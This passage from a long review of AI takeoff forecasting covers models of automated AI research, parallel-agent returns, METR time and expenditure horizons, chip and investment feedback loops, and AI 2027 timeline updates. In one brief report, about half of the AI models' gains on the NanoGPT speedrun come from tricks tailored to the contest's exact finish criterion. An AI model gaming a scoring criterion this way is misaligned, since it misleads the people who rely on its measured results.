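At the central estimates, doubling cumulative research makes AI 2.1 times as efficient and raises the ceiling set by human tasks 11-fold. Efficiency is therefore the likely bottleneck. It was the lower of the two in 80 percent of the simulations.

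The capability estimate depends on a benchmark whose designers chose the mix of short and long tasks, and real AI research may include far more work that takes months. The estimate has some room for error, though, because with the other inputs at their central values, the capability condition holds as long as each doubling of the horizon automates more than about 23 percent of the remaining work.

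The 49 percent is the share of 200,000 random draws in which both returns exceed 1, and Tadepalli says explicitly that it is not the probability of an explosion. The draws come from ranges chosen to cover the published estimates. σ, for example, is drawn uniformly from 0 to 0.83, which reflects the spread in the literature more than anyone's considered belief. The lower of the two returns is 0.99 in the typical draw, almost exactly at the threshold, and any wide range of guesses centred on a threshold will put about half of them above it.

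Other choices of data would change the central estimate. Using only the price-based estimate would raise the efficiency returns to 1.36. Using only one of the other three, which counts just the algorithmic gains that don't depend on scale, would lower them to about 0.1. Tadepalli also counts only staff as research input. Using Ho and Whitfill's figure for the combined growth of OpenAI's staff and compute, 3.2-fold a year, would put the efficiency returns at 0.79.

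Every draw also relies on the model's structure, which omits experiment compute. The model represents AI with better research judgement than any person only as a gain in efficiency on tasks AI can already do.

### Can many copies replace a better researcher?

Tadepalli separates capability from efficiency because in the Jones model, enough weak researchers can do the work of a strong one. Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In the task model, if the students can't do one of Radford's tasks, adding more of them doesn't make up for it.

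The example is most relevant while AI is still weaker than the best researchers. If AI matched them at every task, the question would be what a million researchers of that quality could do together. Tadepalli's model is little help in answering that, because it still treats quantity and quality as interchangeable within a single task.

Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that extra researchers help only as far as the work can be divided into different useful parts and put back together. Two teams that discover the same algorithm achieve no more than one, whereas adding a second identical factory doubles the output of goods. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of designing and testing.

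Trammell therefore adds to the Jones model a limit that depends on the tools for coordinating researchers. If those tools improve at least as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual conclusions hold. If they improve faster than AI technology in general but more slowly than the number of researchers, an explosion still happens, but later. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation could bring faster progress without lasting acceleration.

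Trammell expects a big one-time gain when AI replaces people, because copies of one model can share code, logs and context without years of training. But the copies also make similar mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr.

The futurist Ramez Naam argued in October 2026 that the gains from parallel agents flatten out much faster than forecasts of an explosion assume. Naam cites an example by Eth and Davidson in which twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. He reads Chan and colleagues as assuming an even larger gain, with doubled research labour making software improve about 2.6 times as fast. In experiments with larger teams of agents, Naam finds that extra agents help a team get through many problems faster but do little to help it solve harder ones. In the clearest results, each time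 the number of agents is multiplied by the same factor, the added gain stays the same or shrinks, and sometimes the gains may stop altogether.

Logarithmic returns to adding research agents would prevent a software intelligence explosion. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency takes 50 percent more research than the last and also doubles the number of agents. If research output is proportional to the number of agents, the eleventh doubling takes about an eighteenth as long as the first. If returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of agents adds only as much output as the original group produced, progress speeds up for a few doublings and then slows, and the eleventh doubling takes about five times as long as the first.

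Naam also cites OpenAI data in which tokens used per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. At that rate, doubling experiments would take over a thousand times the tokens. This is weak evidence about parallel agents, however, because the number of chips also limits how many experiments researchers can run, and some of the tokens may have gone into designing better experiments.

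The most striking case on the other side is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open problem in mathematics, which used about 10,000 agents working together for 88 hours. Naam replies that the number of agents doesn't show what the additional ones contributed. Running 100 agents on the same problem for comparison would help settle this.

Noah Smith, the economist who republished Naam's post, doubts that an intelligence explosion matters much while the underlying models keep improving so steadily. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports a more direct counterargument from Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI is now very good at, in which enormous persistence brings many results within reach.

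Naam's evidence also depends on how one measures the gains. If equal steps in a test score multiply the odds of a right answer by the same factor, a score that rises with the logarithm of the number of agents means that the odds rise as a power of that number. That would fit the Jones model, although the power could be small. Naam's second chart also extends the curves to a billion agents, far beyond the data, which Naam admits are thinner than one would like.

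Trammell proposes a more useful experiment, in which larger and larger groups of agents work on the same research problem for the same length of time, to see when additional agents start to duplicate each other's work. Holding the time fixed would separate the inefficiency of working in parallel from the effect of ideas getting harder to find.

### Picking the low apples

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why running an agent twice might not give twice the result, even without any problem of coordination. Possible improvements to an algorithm are like apples on a tree. An agent picks quickly and cheaply, but it can reach only the low apples, while people can reach them all. The share of apples left on the tree is

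$$h\,e^{-v_H x_H - v_A x_A} + (1-h)\,e^{-v_H x_H}$$

Here *h* is the share of apples within the agent's reach, $x_H$ and $x_A$ are the amounts spent on people and agents, and $v_H$ and $v_A$ are the rates at which each finds unpicked apples per dollar.

Suppose that agents can reach 40 percent of the apples and search five times as fast as people for the same money. If people would pick 63 percent of the apples for the first million dollars, the model gives these results:

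| Amount spent | Apples picked by people alone | Apples picked by agents alone |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 10% | 16% |
| $440,000 | 36% | 36% |
| $1 million | 63% | 40% |
| $2 million | 86% | 40% |

The best plan is to spend about the first $200,000 on agents and the rest on people. With a million dollars, this plan picks 66 percent of the apples, compared with 63 percent for people alone. The agents' fivefold speed saves surprisingly little because people would have found many of the same apples.

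The model also implies that each new generation of agents brings a jump in progress, followed by a return to the old rate. Overall progress would still look smooth, because companies release new models often and people also use AI in their own work. The usual models of AI research instead predict a permanently faster rate, since they treat AI as either speeding up people or replacing them completely.

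Cunningham and Shetty collected evidence up to early 2026. In one run by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent tried about 700 changes to a small language model's training over two days. It kept about 20, which together cut the training time by around 11 percent. Karpathy had missed these improvements, but most were adjustments to settings. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, two of the changes from AI systems brought gains of about 1 percent each. The contest's human contributors had invented an optimiser, Muon, which cut training time by 21 percent and which developers of much larger models have since adopted.

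The evidence about mathematics from that period is out of date. Cunningham and Shetty quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who said that AI was good at solving the easiest of many open problems. Navier–Stokes was not an easy problem, so the agents' mathematical ability grew greatly within months. The model allows for this growth, but it gives no way to predict how capable the next generation will be.

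### What more spending on agents buys

Cunningham and Shetty's model led to a measure of agents called the expenditure horizon, which METR (2026) defines as the budget at which people and agents would make equal progress on a problem. On a smaller budget, agents would make more progress than people. In the apple example, the horizon is $440,000.

METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun in July 2026. Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that people need about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1 percent cut in training time. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each for AI usage and chips, and checked every claimed gain with repeated runs. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5 percent faster and GPT-5.5 about 1 percent faster, equivalent to one or two typical human contributions. Their expenditure horizons were $3,300 and $2,300. The apparent gains from two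 older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were noise.

The contest's maintainer would have accepted 50 to 60 percent of the newer models' gains. The rest came from tricks tailored to the contest's exact finish criterion, such as stopping training as soon as the loss reached the target.

The horizon depends heavily on the cost of human work, which METR estimated only roughly. If people needed $1,000 for each 1 percent gain, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would fall to $120, and if they needed $10,000, it would rise to $14,400. METR's set-up was inefficient, with experiments taking 70 to 90 percent of the money, but METR thinks cheaper experiments would change the horizons little.

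These results were out of date within three months. In October, *TasteVal* (2026) compared how well AI models and human experts choose experiments. On the four tasks where it tracked total spending, Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the experts at lower cost at every budget tested, so *TasteVal* could not define an expenditure horizon for the model. METR had already considered this possibility. If it held across all frontier AI research, many definitions would count AI research as automated. Four tasks cover only a small part of that research, and the human experts varied greatly, but *TasteVal* found no clear sign that a larger chip budget would have let the experts overtake the models.

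Across a wider range of tasks, money seems to matter less than ability. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, recalculated METR's time horizons with a cap on AI spending per task. Even when the cap was one thirty-second of what a person would cost, the horizon doubled about every three months, barely slower than without a cap.

Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, similarly concludes that agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all, so companies may spend little on agents that are worth a great deal. If one percent more spending on agents adds only 0.2 percent more value, a company that spends sensibly will stop increasing its spending when the agents' total value is five times their cost. Agents' small share of a research budget is therefore not evidence that they contribute little.

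### Growth spurts and narrow acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues describe growth spurts in which AI can improve only one of two processes in training. The feedback loop weakens as that process takes up a smaller share of the compute.

Suppose training consists of two processes, and AI can improve only the one that uses 90 percent of the compute. Suppose also that AI improves that process 1.4 percent faster for each one percent gain in overall training efficiency, and another 0.5 percent faster for each one percent by which the process has already improved. Progress in overall efficiency then accelerates until training is about 3.75 times as efficient as at the start. By then the improved process uses only about five-eighths of the compute, and progress starts to slow. Training can never become more than ten times as efficient unless somebody improves the other process too.

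A growth spurt can also end because a process is close to its limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that runs at 50 percent of a chip's maximum efficiency, which can become at most twice as efficient. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as reducing the cost of running finished models, and least with new model architectures.

The acceleration could also continue but be limited to AI research. The feedback loop depends only on the abilities that help AI improve algorithms, which may be very different from those that would make it useful to a hospital or a law firm. Suppose the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency doubles every year, but each percent of extra efficiency adds half as much to broad abilities as it did the year before. AI would then get better at AI research at an accelerating pace, while its broader usefulness grew at a constant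 rate.

Cunningham and colleagues think broad abilities could fall behind in this way if they depend on data that better algorithms can't supply. The acceleration would probably cover most work that is easy to check, and progress might eventually spill over to other work. This would affect the economy, but very unevenly.

### Research with no people

In the test case, nobody does the tasks that AI can't do. Taken literally, Tadepalli's formula then predicts no research, because every task is essential when σ is below 1. In practice, AI would do most of those tasks badly instead of leaving them undone, which the model represents as low efficiency.

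If AI could do every task, the capability condition would no longer apply, and efficiency alone would decide the outcome. With λ at 1, efficiency returns of 1.07 mean that each doubling of efficiency takes about 4 percent less time than the last, which is too small a speedup to call an explosion. At the low end of the 95 percent interval for returns, each doubling would take 2.3 times as long as the last, and at the high end it would take about a third less time. Tadepalli warns that the model is unsuited to full automation, so these figures are only a rough guide.

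The apple-picking model instead assumes that AI labour is plentiful, so progress depends on how many improvements, the apples, lie just above the agents' reach. Each generation picks every apple it can reach, and the apples make the next generation taller. Suppose that each extra unit of height brings three new apples within reach, and that each apple adds 0.4 units to the next generation's height. Every gain in height then leads to a gain 1.2 times as large in the next generation, so progress accelerates. With two new apples per unit of height, each gain is only 0.8 times the last. Starting from a first gain of one unit, all the gains together would total five units, and the remaining apples would stay out of reach.

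## Hardware and investment feedback loops

The test case holds the stock of chips fixed, but companies buy more chips every year. AI could help supply them by designing better chips, helping to build the factories that make them, and earning the money that pays for them. More or better chips would then run more AI researchers, more experiments and larger training runs. New chips take much longer to arrive than new code, so the timing of these loops matters as much as their strength.

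### Better chip designs

OpenAI began using its o3-mini model in early 2025 to help design Jalapeño, its first custom chip for running trained models. The design team estimates that changes proposed by its models cut the circuit area of two of the chip's main units by 13 and 10 percent. In November 2026 OpenAI also reported gains of up to 14 percent for circuits in AMD's flagship graphics chip, on a combined measure of power, performance and area. OpenAI counts this as about a year of progress in less than five months.

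That is roughly 2.4 times the usual pace, but only for the design step. According to the Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, engineering samples of Jalapeño were running by June 2026, and OpenAI expected small deployments around the end of the year and a broad rollout in 2027. One turn of the loop therefore takes at least about two years, even with AI helping from early on.

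The returns to chip research look high. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill start from an *r* of about 5. They reduce it to 3 because human thought is only about 60 percent of the input, then double it to 6 because better chips also allow more capable models. They lower it to 4 because ideas get harder to find, and then by a further, unstated amount because chips are nearing physical limits. They put the chance that this loop alone could sustain acceleration at about 65 percent, compared with 50 percent for software. Both figures assume that AI does all the research and that there is no interference from regulation or other human obstacles.

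### More chip factories

Making chips, unlike designing them, takes physical work, so for AI to run this loop without people, robots would have to build chip factories and more robots. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill argue that twice as many robots could build twice as many robots, which gives an *r* of 1, and that any improvement in robot technology would raise it further. Scarce raw materials could lower it, although in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity. They give this loop an 80 percent chance of sustaining acceleration, the highest of the three, but it relies on robots that can do all the work of building a chip factory, which don't exist yet.

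It is also the slowest loop. Epoch AI's 2025 forecast *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a major upgrade to an existing factory takes about two years and a new cutting-edge factory takes four to five. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, one Taiwanese company makes most of the chips in American AI data centres.

### Revenue that pays for chips

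The investment loop needs no new technology. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives the example of a chip that costs $2 an hour to run and does the work of a human knowledge worker, which could bring in $20 or even $200 an hour. According to Epoch AI, a data centre that Anthropic and Amazon use at New Carlisle has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips and cost about $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100 equivalent. At $20 an hour, each would earn back its cost in about four months, though the price of such work would fall as AI supplied more of it.

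Spending the money takes longer than earning it:

| Loop | What one turn requires | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Writing and testing new methods | Days to months |
| Investment | Buying tens of thousands of chips | Half a year |
| Investment | Building a data centre | 1 to 2 years, or up to 3 for the largest |
| Chip technology | Designing, making and installing a new chip | About 2 years or more |
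| Chip production | Upgrading a factory, or building a new one | 2 years, or 4 to 5 |

Cunningham and colleagues point out that investment could sustain acceleration without better algorithms. If a company reinvests a fixed share of its revenue, this happens when one percent more training compute raises revenue by more than one percent. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, with some exceptions such as Anthropic. OpenAI's compute has grown at least as fast, and better algorithms have also contributed to revenue growth, so one percent more compute probably raises revenue by less than one percent at present. Outside investors also supply most of the companies' money, so budgets currently depend more on investors' expectations than on AI revenue.

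### When weak loops combine

Several feedback loops can together produce an explosion even if each would fade by itself. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) worked out the general condition for this in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their model, progress in one research field helps the others, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

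The condition uses a matrix, *M*, with a row and a column for each quantity that accumulates, such as software efficiency, chip quality or the stock of chips. Each entry is an elasticity:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{d\log \dot{X}_i}{d\log X_j}$$

The entry of *M* in row *i* and column *j* is the percentage by which the monthly gain in quantity *i* rises when quantity *j* is one percent higher. Growth accelerates if the dominant eigenvalue of *M*, which measures the combined strength of all the loops, is above 1.

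Suppose that the number of AI researchers is proportional to software efficiency multiplied by chip quality, because a gain in either lets a company run more copies. Suppose also that one percent more researchers raises the monthly gain in software by 0.7 percent and the monthly gain in chip quality by 0.6 percent. The matrix is then

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.7 \\ 0.6 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

If software improves by 0.7 percent in a month and chips by 0.6 percent, there are 1.3 percent more researchers. The monthly gain in software then rises by 0.7 × 1.3 = 0.91 percent, and the monthly gain in chip quality by 0.6 × 1.3 = 0.78 percent. Constant percentage growth would require these gains to rise by only 0.7 and 0.6 percent, so growth in both accelerates. Each gain rises by 1.3 times the required amount, and this ratio is the dominant eigenvalue. If chips stopped improving, the monthly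 gain in software would rise by only 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 percent, so software's percentage growth rate would fall.

In this example the eigenvalue is the sum of the two returns, 0.7 and 0.6. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill also add up the *r* of each loop. They put the chance of sustained acceleration at 75 percent for software and chip technology together, and at 90 percent with chip production included. They warn that the returns are correlated, since every loop would be weaker if, for example, extra intelligence turned out to help research very little.

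The rule also shows why partial automation can be enough. Suppose AI did all software research but only a fraction of chip research, with a fixed number of people doing the rest. If people and AI could substitute for each other reasonably well, the bottom row of the matrix would shrink in proportion to that fraction, and AI would have to do more than half of the chip research to push the eigenvalue above 1. With an *r* of 3 for chips instead of 0.6, AI would need to do only slightly more than a tenth.

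### A singularity within six years

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also simulated an economy using trends in AI progress. With AI doing all software research and 5 percent of the work in every other sector, output reached infinity within six years. If AI did the same share of tasks everywhere, including research, 13 percent would be enough for explosive growth, and 8 percent would double the economy's long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in the production of ordinary goods, because returns in hardware have fallen more slowly than elsewhere.

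The thresholds are low mainly because the main model assumes that σ between tasks is 1, so human work sets no ceiling on output. Suppose a sector automates 5 percent of its tasks and then receives a million times as much AI labour as its human staff provides. If σ is 1, output rises about 2.4-fold and would keep rising as AI labour grew. With the σ of 0.61 that Tadepalli used for research tasks, output could rise by at most 14 percent, however much AI labour the sector had.

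Davidson, Halperin and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks are important but show that an explosion can still happen if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. The forecast then depends on the speed of automation, which nobody knows how to predict. The simulation also relies on historical estimates of the returns to research, including the 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues, whose measured rate of progress may be too high.

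The six-year figure is less robust than the prediction of an explosion. The paper acknowledges that if the eigenvalue is only slightly above 1, output could take many decades to reach infinity. Even with no construction delays, a single loop with an elasticity of 1.1 and a first doubling of one year would take about 15 years to do so.

### Can the supply of chips keep growing?

The computing power of the AI chips added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. *Data Insights*, Epoch AI's running list of findings, shows total capacity up 2.6-fold in a year and the capacity to run AI agents up 4.6-fold. The second figure is probably more relevant to an intelligence explosion, since agents would do the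 research.

The leading companies' computing power has grown faster than the world's total. OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in both 2024 and 2025, and better chips raised the growth in its computing power to about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Anthropic's compute spending is also growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. They can sustain this for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. But a company with a tenth of all AI compute, growing fourfold a year while the total grows 2.6-fold, would own all of it in a little over five years.

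Several things could slow the total:

- **Construction time.** Epoch AI's 2025 forecast estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a project and seeing its results. Investors will want to see those results before they pay for the next step. On the trend at the time, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, and the forecast moves this to about 2035. But xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years is typical, and AI might shorten other projects too.
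- **Power.** AI chips already draw tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If compute grows 2.6-fold a year and each watt delivers a third more computing annually, as OpenAI's figures imply, power use nearly doubles every year. Thirty gigawatts would become more than 400 in four years, not far below the average electricity demand of the whole United States.
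- **Capital.** The same Epoch AI page projected in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Beyond that point they have to borrow, raise money or draw on savings. Demand doesn't seem to be the problem, since customers' use of AI appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to serve it, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).
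- **Local opposition.** Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local resistance. Cancellations over three years came to $85 billion, which would pay for two or three sites like New Carlisle.
- **The size of the economy.** Spending of a trillion dollars a year that grew 2.2-fold annually would exceed the whole world's output in about six years. Economists call this running out of GDP.

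The last limit disappears if AI makes the economy grow explosively, as in the simulation. There is little sign of such growth so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. An economy growing at anything like that rate could not keep paying for compute to double every year.

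### How growing chips change the test case

In the test case, where the number of chips is fixed, software progress fades if *r* is below 1. If the number of chips instead grows at a steady rate, software progress settles at a steady rate too, because the new chips keep adding AI researchers. If the number of researchers is proportional to software efficiency multiplied by the number of chips, software efficiency eventually doubles $r/(1-r)$ times as often as the number of chips. If experiments limit research and the compute each one needs stays the same, research effort grows only as fast as the number of chips, and software efficiency doubles *r* times as often as the number of chips.

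| *r* | Chips fixed | Chips grow 1.5-fold a year | Chips grow 2.6-fold a year | Chips grow 2.6-fold, but experiments limit research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | fades | 1.5-fold | 2.6-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 0.7 | fades | 2.6-fold | 9.3-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 0.8 | fades | 5.1-fold | 46-fold | 2.1-fold |
| 1.2 | accelerates | accelerates | accelerates | 3.1-fold |

The last four columns show how fast software efficiency grows each year in the long run. A 46-fold rate is hard to believe because it requires an enormous number of researchers to work in parallel without duplicating each other's work. But even modest growth in chips keeps software progress from fading out, and a shortage of experiment compute then limits its speed instead of nearly halting it.

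If *r* for software is well above 1 and experiments don't slow research, new chips make little difference to the early explosion. In Chan and colleagues' example, nine doublings of software efficiency take about 17 months, less time than it takes to upgrade a chip factory. If *r* for software is below 1 but the loops have a combined *r* above 1, progress still accelerates, but only as fast as people and machines can build data centres and factories. This explosion would probably take years to build up, and a shortage of power or money could interrupt it.

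## Extrapolating time horizons

Some of the best-known forecasts of an intelligence explosion extend the past trend in a measure of AI capability to estimate when AI will be able to do the work of AI researchers. They leave out chips, data and research effort. The measure they use most is METR's time horizon.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected 170 tasks, mostly in programming and machine learning. The quickest takes a skilled person about a second and the longest about 30 hours. One three-second task is to pick the shell script out of four file names, and one eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast. Professionals did most of the tasks against the clock, and the geometric mean of their successful times set each task's length. Each AI model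 then tried every task about eight times, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to its results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{s}}$$

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *s* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50 percent. The horizon for 80 percent success is typically about a fifth as long. Because the curve is symmetrical, the model has about a 20 percent chance on tasks five times as long as *h*.

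The horizon measures task difficulty, and AI usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

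Horizons rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025. On METR's later figures, they doubled every 196 days over that period. METR (2026) enlarged the test to 228 tasks, and on the new version horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Some of this speed-up comes from the change of tasks, because horizons on the old tasks doubled every 165 days from 2023. The new tasks lowered the horizon estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent.

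The test also has too few hard tasks to measure the newest models reliably. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for just five of those, estimating the rest. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. The chart ends with that model (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*), so later models have no comparable reading.

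### Extending the line

A simple forecast needs only a starting point and a doubling time. Claude Opus 4.6, which METR measured in February 2026, had a horizon of 12 hours. If a working month is 167 hours and a working year is 2,000, it takes this long to get from there to longer horizons:

| Assumed trend | One month | One year | Ten years | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 196 days | 2.0 years | 4.0 years | 5.7 years | never |
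| Doubles every 131 days | 1.4 years | 2.6 years | 3.8 years | never |
| Doubles every 89 days | 0.9 years | 1.8 years | 2.6 years | never |
| First doubling takes 131 days, each later one 10% less than the last | 1.2 years | 1.9 years | 2.4 years | 3.6 years |

Kwa and colleagues' central forecast in 2025 was that AI would reach a one-month time horizon in mid-2029. If the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 continued, they expected this around 2027, or possibly in late 2026.

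The first three rows describe steady progress. To predict an explosion from them, a forecaster has to decide which horizon would let AI take over AI research, then use one of the other theories to work out what happens next. The trend in the last row bends upward without these added steps.

### Why doublings might get easier

Moving from one-hour to two-hour tasks may require new skills, such as planning, testing one's own work and recovering from a wrong turn. A system that can complete a year-long project must already have those skills, so it probably needs to improve very little to complete a two-year project. If so, each doubling of the time horizon takes less improvement than the one before, and the doublings come faster even if capability improves steadily and AI does none of the research.

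A second argument is that an AI able to match people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible, horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially. This seems right, but it doesn't show when the faster growth would begin.

In one simple model, a task is a chain of steps, each with the same small chance of a fatal mistake, and doubling the time horizon never gets easier. To have a 50 percent chance of completing 100 steps, a system can have at most about a 0.7 percent chance of a fatal mistake at each step. It has to halve that rate to complete 200 steps equally often, and halve it again for 400. The argument for shorter doubling times therefore depends on AI learning to notice and repair its own mistakes, so that they no longer add up.

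METR's data contain a stretch of easy doublings at short task lengths. Nguyen and Fithian used the data to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models crossed the easy stretch after GPT-4, which may explain part of the faster growth since 2023.

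For longer tasks, Nguyen and Fithian found that each doubling of length adds roughly the same amount of difficulty. METR similarly found that an exponential curve fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. But these findings are only limited evidence against the argument that doublings get easier, because the longest tasks in the test take a few working days and the argument is mainly about projects of months and years.

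### From AI 2027 to the latest forecasts

The argument for shorter doublings became widely known through *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). Published in April 2025, the scenario described month by month how AI might become superintelligent by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, runs the AI Futures Project, which produced it. In the scenario, time horizons grew to months of work by late 2026 and more than a year by the end of 2027. Once AI could do all the coding, the forecast depended on AI speeding up its own improvement.

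In the accelerating case of the project's 2025 model, each doubling took 10 percent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes five months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whether it is now a minute or a day. If the reduction is 5 percent instead, it takes 100 months. The date therefore depends mostly on the size of the reduction, which nobody has measured.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) linked time horizons to effective compute instead of calendar time, so progress slows if chip supply grows more slowly and speeds up if AI improves the algorithms. It predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's previous model did, largely because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

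The AI Futures Project calls the first milestone an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 after METR released revised data. The update also cut the time horizon required for the milestone from three years to one, which by itself brings the date forward by about six months at a doubling time of four months.

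Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged in August that it was unclear which horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift (how many times faster AI makes software engineers). Kokotajlo's uplift forecast starts with engineers working twice as fast with AI, and the gain above normal speed doubles every five months. An Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up, so the gain has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed. That takes just over four doublings, which puts the forecast at May 2028.

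The three methods gave similar dates, but the forecasters still disagreed. After adjusting for things the model leaves out, they gave median dates for an Automated Coder of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). Lifland's range was wide, with a 90th percentile in 2070.

Three months later, all of them had moved to 2027 for a harder milestone. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive that year unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define it roughly as an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

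METR's review of Anthropic influenced them most. They read it as evidence that AI was already making the company's progress 1.7 times as fast, so they reran their model and kept only the simulations that matched this figure. Half of those reached the milestone by February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave later dates. The latest, mid-2028, came from extrapolating staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work.

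Before the filtering, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. Either the estimate of 1.7 is too high or the model was wrong about how AI speeds up research, and in both cases the few simulations that pass the filter are unreliable. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's error but reached no firm conclusion.

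The blogger thezvi puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, mainly objects that evidence of AI automating AI research gives little indication of how quickly it would then master other fields.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, unlike most research. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or a changing environment, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. But performance improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks.

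In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the difference is much larger in real use. Using internal company figures, Naam estimates that the length of task AI completes 80 percent of the time is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates that convert ECI scores into time horizons are 33 and 41 times as long, and those from the original *AI 2027* scenario are over 100 times as long.

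Part of this gap comes from whose working time is used to measure task length. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same problems, and METR's task lengths are closer to contractors' times. If OpenAI's figure reflects people who know its code, 16 minutes of their work would take a contractor between 80 minutes and nearly five hours. METR measured about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview at the same success rate, so the two estimates may largely agree.

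A constant gap would only delay the forecasts. A 33-fold gap takes five doublings to close, or less than two years at 131 days each. A growing gap would mean that the trend itself is too steep, and Naam points out that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* had estimated a gap of only two or three times for internal company tasks, with no sign that it was growing rapidly. Four months of data from one company can't settle whether the gap is growing, but that question matters more for forecasts than the size of the gap today.

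Redwood Research found an error in the other direction on software tasks that are easy and inexpensive to check. Time horizons on those tasks seem to be about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, while the Redwood researcher had expected them to be four times as long. A single time horizon therefore doesn't show how much AI capability varies between kinds of work.

### How much of the trend is compute?

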